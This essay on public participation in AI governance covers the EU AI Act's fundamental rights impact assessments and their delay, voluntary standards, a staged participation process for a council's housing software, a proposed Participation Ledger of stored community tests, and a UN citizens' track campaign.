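The fundamental rights impact assessment is the part of the AI Act closest to participation. The rule, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 27 AI Act Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Before using a high-risk system, they must describe how, how often and for how long they will use it, and which groups of people it is likely to affect. They must also identify the risks to those people, plan what to do if harm occurs, and notify a regulator.

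The town council with the housing software could do all of this without speaking to any applicants. Consultation is mentioned only in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a European law but don't create duties. Under the European Commission's *Recital 96*, organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society "where appropriate", to collect relevant information. This relies only on the argument from knowledge and gives applicants no say in what the council decides.

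Even the duty to carry out an assessment does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone it, partly because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and welfare, and 2 August 2028 for rules on AI inside regulated products. The delay covers organisations that use AI as well as those that supply it, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

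The Act's other provisions on participation are also weak. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct, which may include involving stakeholders in design. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, but this duty doesn't require employers to ask for their views. An advisory forum will include civil society alongside industry and academia (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 150*), but it advises officials on applying the law and has no role in designing AI systems.

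In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that all but smaller organisations should involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible, and give them six weeks to reply. The final AI Act left this out. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, describes a broader decision to move away from an approach centred on whether AI fits the values of the communities where people will use it.

The EU's older data protection law is stricter on this point. An organisation that assesses a risky use of personal data "shall seek the views" of the people concerned or their representatives, "where appropriate". That qualification allows exceptions, but consultation is the default.

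Much now depends on the questionnaire that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, has to write for fundamental rights impact assessments. The Commission planned to issue it with guidelines during 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, considers stakeholder engagement essential to an assessment and asked the Commission to consult on the questionnaire too. CECU, a Spanish consumer federation, warned in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) that a simplified process would feed a "tick box culture". It wants affected groups to deliberate with experts during each assessment. Public authorities that want to do this can already use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human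 Rights, or the explicitly participatory version in *Proposing PaFRIA*, but both are optional.

### What the standards ask for

Organisations outside the EU, and many inside it, look to three other sets of documents:

- **The US framework.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary. Among the practices it describes are collecting feedback from outside the development team and giving affected communities a way to report problems and appeal decisions. It also provides for consulting those communities during assessments, "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". On that wording, a company that tolerates more risk to other people can consult fewer of them.
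- **The ISO/IEC standards.** ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) covers how an organisation manages its AI, and companies can pay an auditor to certify that they meet it. Those that want the certificate must identify interested parties, decide which of their needs to address, and assess the consequences of their AI for individuals and societies. They can do this at a desk. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives more detail on impact assessments, but as guidance.
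- **The Council of Europe's method.** HUDERIA (2024), a way of assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, takes participation most seriously. Engaging stakeholders is one of its four main elements, alongside analysing the context, assessing the risks and planning how to reduce them. It isn't binding. The Council's treaty on AI does bind the states that ratify it, but it asks them only to make sure that risk management considers the views of people whose rights are at stake "where appropriate".

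Standards could still make participation a firmer requirement. The law presumes that a company complies with the AI Act's requirements if it follows an official European standard covering them, so companies would have a strong reason to carry out a participation step included in such a standard. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research, they had published only one of these standards by October 2026, on quality management, and were still writing the rest.

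Laws in other fields show that legislators can make participation mandatory. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) describes India's 2013 land acquisition law. Before the government takes land for a private company's project with a public purpose, 80% of the affected families must consent. An assessment of the social impact must also involve the families and go through public discussion. The comparison doesn't hold for general-purpose models, because nobody can list the people they affect. But a housing council knows who its applicants are, and Amsterdam knew who received welfare, so for systems like theirs, the difficulty of finding the right people is a poor reason for leaving them out.

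### A process by stage

*Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) divides development into five phases: framing the problem, design, implementation, deployment and maintenance. In each phase, citizens, specialists and engineers would make decisions together, guided by questions such as who will pay for audits and what should trigger the withdrawal of a model. The proposal came out of a literature review and four workshops in Montréal with 20 researchers, practitioners and civil-society advocates. Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that none of the 20 was a lay citizen. Nobody has yet measured what the process would cost or whether it would reduce harm.

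*Guiding Principles for Ethical Participatory Engagement*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, gives more guidance on how to treat participants. It regards all participation as labour, so organisers should ask for consent, let people withdraw and offer to pay them. Organisers should also openly address the fact that developers hold the information and make the decisions. Companies should consider inclusion when applying their other principles too. For example, documentation that only engineers can understand does little for transparency.

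The table applies these ideas to the council's housing software. Unlike *Co-Producing AI*, it separates the decision to build from the framing of the problem. It also lists a record for every stage, so that an outsider can check what happened.

| Stage | Decision still open | Who takes part | What they can change | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | Should software rank applicants at all? | Applicants, tenants and elected councillors | Applicants can object or propose an alternative, and councillors must answer before they vote | The objection, the written answer and the vote |
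| Problem definition | What would a better allocation look like? | Applicants, including some without an address, and housing staff | The goal and the list of harms to avoid | The problem statement before and after, with reasons |
| Data | Which facts about people may the software use? | Applicants and a data protection officer | Fields to add or remove, and limits on reuse | A list of fields, with the source of each change |
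| Model | How many points should local ties earn, and which errors are worse? | The same applicants, with engineers | Weights and cut-offs | The options, their effect on each group and the choice |
| Evaluation | What must the software get right? | People whom its errors would hurt most | Tests and pass marks | Each test, who proposed it and the results |
| Release | Is it ready? | A standing panel of applicants, and the responsible official | The panel can delay release if a test fails | A signed decision with the test results |
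| Monitoring | Should the council keep, repair or withdraw it? | The panel, caseworkers and anyone who complains | New tests, pauses and a fresh vote on withdrawal | Complaints, reruns, pauses and replies |

The first row matters most because the later ones apply only if the software goes ahead. It would give the housing applicants a public answer from elected councillors before the council signs a contract, something Amsterdam's welfare recipients did not get.

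*Co-Producing AI* is less clear about who would have the final power to reject a system. Mushkani and colleagues support community veto rights, yet in the maintenance phase their citizen assemblies "may recommend" suspending a system. They also mention possible conflicts between a veto and an organisation's ordinary lines of accountability, but have not studied them. In the table, the panel can delay a system, but the councillors make the final decision. A community with more at stake, or less reason to trust its councillors, might want more power than this.

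In the model stage, applicants can take part without knowing how the software works. Engineers could prepare three versions that give local ties 0, 10 or 20 points and show who would move up or down the list under each. This would take the engineers about a day and give everyone else a choice they can understand, but participants in most published projects never get such a choice.

If the council's supplier builds on a general-purpose model, some decisions about the data and the model may have been made before the council starts. Mushkani and colleagues ask how participants' feedback could affect a model that somebody else has trained, but they don't answer the question. The council can at least choose a supplier that lets the panel test each new version.

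None of this binds the supplier unless the council puts it in the contract. The council could, for instance, hold back a third of the price until the supplier has delivered the records for evaluation and release. When a company builds software for its own use, there is no such buyer, so a regulator would have to apply the pressure.

### How a concern becomes a stored test

Records like these tend to end up in separate reports that nobody reads when the software changes. The Participation Ledger, which Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposed in February, is a database that would link them. One of the paper's examples concerns software that draws pictures of possible public spaces for residents to discuss:

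1. **A concern.** At a workshop, residents notice that pictures of a waterfront promenade leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. A facilitator stores the request that produced the pictures and the residents' reasons. The entry also records how others may use this material and what the residents receive for it.
2. **A change.** The developers alter the software's instructions so that it must show ramps and unbroken paths. They link this change to the residents' entry.
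3. **A test.** The ledger stores a fixed set of requests and the residents' own criteria for judging the pictures. Community tests can take many forms, but this one has to be repeatable.
4. **A first run.** The current version passes, and the organisation switches on the picture generator.
5. **A rerun.** Months later the developers install a new version. The same test fails, and the ledger records that the problem has come back.
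6. **A pause.** A "steward", such as a community organisation, issues a "capability voucher" that suspends the picture generator until the developers fix it and the test passes.
7. **A credit.** The residents who contributed the test receive credit because it caught a fault. The organisation decides beforehand what a credit is worth, and it can pay a group or use pseudonyms instead of storing names.

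The stored test is the most useful part because it can protect residents from faults in later versions, while a workshop report records only what they disliked about one version. The test also gives residents a reason to expect payment after the workshop ends, since their work is still preventing faults.

A test is hard to repeat reliably when software produces a different picture each time. Suppose the test uses 20 pictures, 18 of which must show an unbroken path, and the software draws the path correctly 90% of the time. The software will fail about a third of its runs by chance, even if it hasn't changed. With 200 pictures and a pass mark of 170, it would fail only about 1% of the time, while a worse version that succeeded 80% of the time would fail about 96% of the time. A steward who can pause a service needs a test that seldom raises false alarms, but someone then has to check 200 pictures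 instead of 20.

The ledger records what developers claim to have done in response to a concern, but it cannot prove that the concern caused the change. Each entry carries a digital fingerprint, so an auditor can tell if someone has rewritten it later, but a developer can still leave out an awkward complaint. Mushkani suggests letting stewards co-sign changes, or refusing to release any version that lacks the required links and tests. A voucher is only a request unless the organisation has agreed to be bound, so both measures depend on that agreement.

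So far the ledger is only a specification. Mushkani checked that software could read and validate sample entries, then compared the public documents of four urban AI projects with what the ledger would require. Three projects gave enough detail about how they recruited people, and one gave enough about payment. None fully explained the terms of consent or linked specific contributions to specific changes. No organisation has yet used the ledger on a working public system, so nobody knows whether stewards would use their vouchers or whether managers would comply.

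Mushkani co-wrote published papers on three of those four projects. In one way this makes the findings more telling, because even a researcher devoted to participation had not kept these records. However, Mushkani also wrote the atlas of 131 projects and led the work on *Co-Producing AI* and the proposed right to AI, so although these works support one another, they are not independent evidence that the approach is sound.

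### A citizens' track at the United Nations

A process for one council does not cover decisions that governments make together. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. A coalition of civil-society groups and researchers is campaigning for a "citizens' track" that would give ordinary people a regular place in the Dialogue.

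The campaign began in March with a meeting of more than 50 people, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). Davies's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) set out the campaign's requests. Local assemblies around the world would discuss some of the Dialogue's questions and report back in 2027. Later meetings would connect with a transnational civic assembly, which could contribute to the agenda beforehand and have time in the main sessions. Affected communities would help check whether governments and companies had kept their commitments, and organisers would tell participants what happened to their advice.

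Davies cites as one precedent a climate assembly linked to the COP30 summit, in which 100 people chosen by lot spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject before making recommendations. Another is a British exercise in 2025, in which teachers used shared materials to lead classroom discussions of generative AI. More than 1,000 students contributed in six weeks, and Davies reports that their views led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools. The British case is more encouraging because the education ministry commissioned the exercise and could act on the results. However, Davies works for the campaign, and an outside evaluation might be less positive.

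Campaigners launched their white paper, Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, in Geneva during the Dialogue. Its summary argues that AI policy made without the public will lack legitimacy and may provoke a backlash. MLex's *AI rules need public input to avoid legitimacy crisis* (2026) covered the launch. The campaign also took part in a day of events for civil society and business, which Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes. At the end of July, the campaign published recommendations for the next Dialogue, which takes place in New York in 2027. In September, Citizens' Track on AI was running workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

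The campaign is asking for what Arnstein would call consultation, with a promise of a reply. The Dialogue does not make binding rules, so a citizens' track could influence what governments discuss but could not stop a company from releasing a model. The local assemblies may matter more if they persuade a city or a school to let people make some decisions.

### Would compulsory participation be worth the trouble?

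Participation seems affordable for a system that decides who gets a home, although cost is the usual objection. Paying 15 applicants €25 an hour for 40 hours each would cost €15,000, or about 3% of the €500,000 that Amsterdam estimated it had spent on Smart Check. Facilitators, interpreters and staff time would probably cost several times as much as the applicants' pay. One participant in the Montréal workshops said that monthly meetings were possible "only if the budget covers childcare and travel". The same expense would be absurd for a small charity that wants a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours, and a sensible law would exempt such a charity.

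Delay is a stronger objection when the software would help people. While a council holds workshops, applicants live with the old process, which may be worse. Fixed periods for comment, such as the six weeks the European Parliament proposed, would limit the wait. Legislators set deadlines in the AI Act before the standards were ready, then had to postpone them because compliance was harder than expected. A duty to involve affected people could also be postponed if governments imposed it before anyone had tried a process like the ledger.

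Organised groups may also take over the panel. A tenants' association with the power to pause the housing software could use that power to protect existing tenants from newcomers. Choosing the panel by lot from among applicants would make it harder to capture, though its members would need more help to stand up to officials and suppliers. Limiting pauses to cases in which a stored test has failed would prevent a steward from stopping the software merely to win a concession, but nobody could then pause it over a harm that no test covers. An emergency pause of a few days, which councillors would then have to confirm or lift, would deal with most such cases.

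Participation can also wear people out. If a city had 40 AI systems and held one session for each system at each of the seven stages, it would need 280 sessions, and the same few volunteers would probably attend many of them. Stored tests reduce this burden because residents don't have to repeat a complaint every time a supplier updates its software. A city could also reserve the full process for systems that people can't avoid and whose errors do serious damage, and use a short survey or nothing for the rest.

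The hardest problem is that organisations may comply only on paper. Mushkani warns that they might fill in the ledger's fields without sharing any power, and credits could tempt people to submit worthless tests. A duty to consult is particularly easy to satisfy, because one badly attended meeting is enough. It would be harder to fake compliance with a duty to give written reasons. In 2017 Europe's data protection authorities advised organisations to record their reasons for not seeking people's views, or for going ahead against them. The AI Office could ask for both explanations in its questionnaire, which organisations will have to send to a regulator. The form can't create a duty to consult, but from December 2027 a council that had ignored its housing applicants would have to explain why in writing or leave the answer blank.
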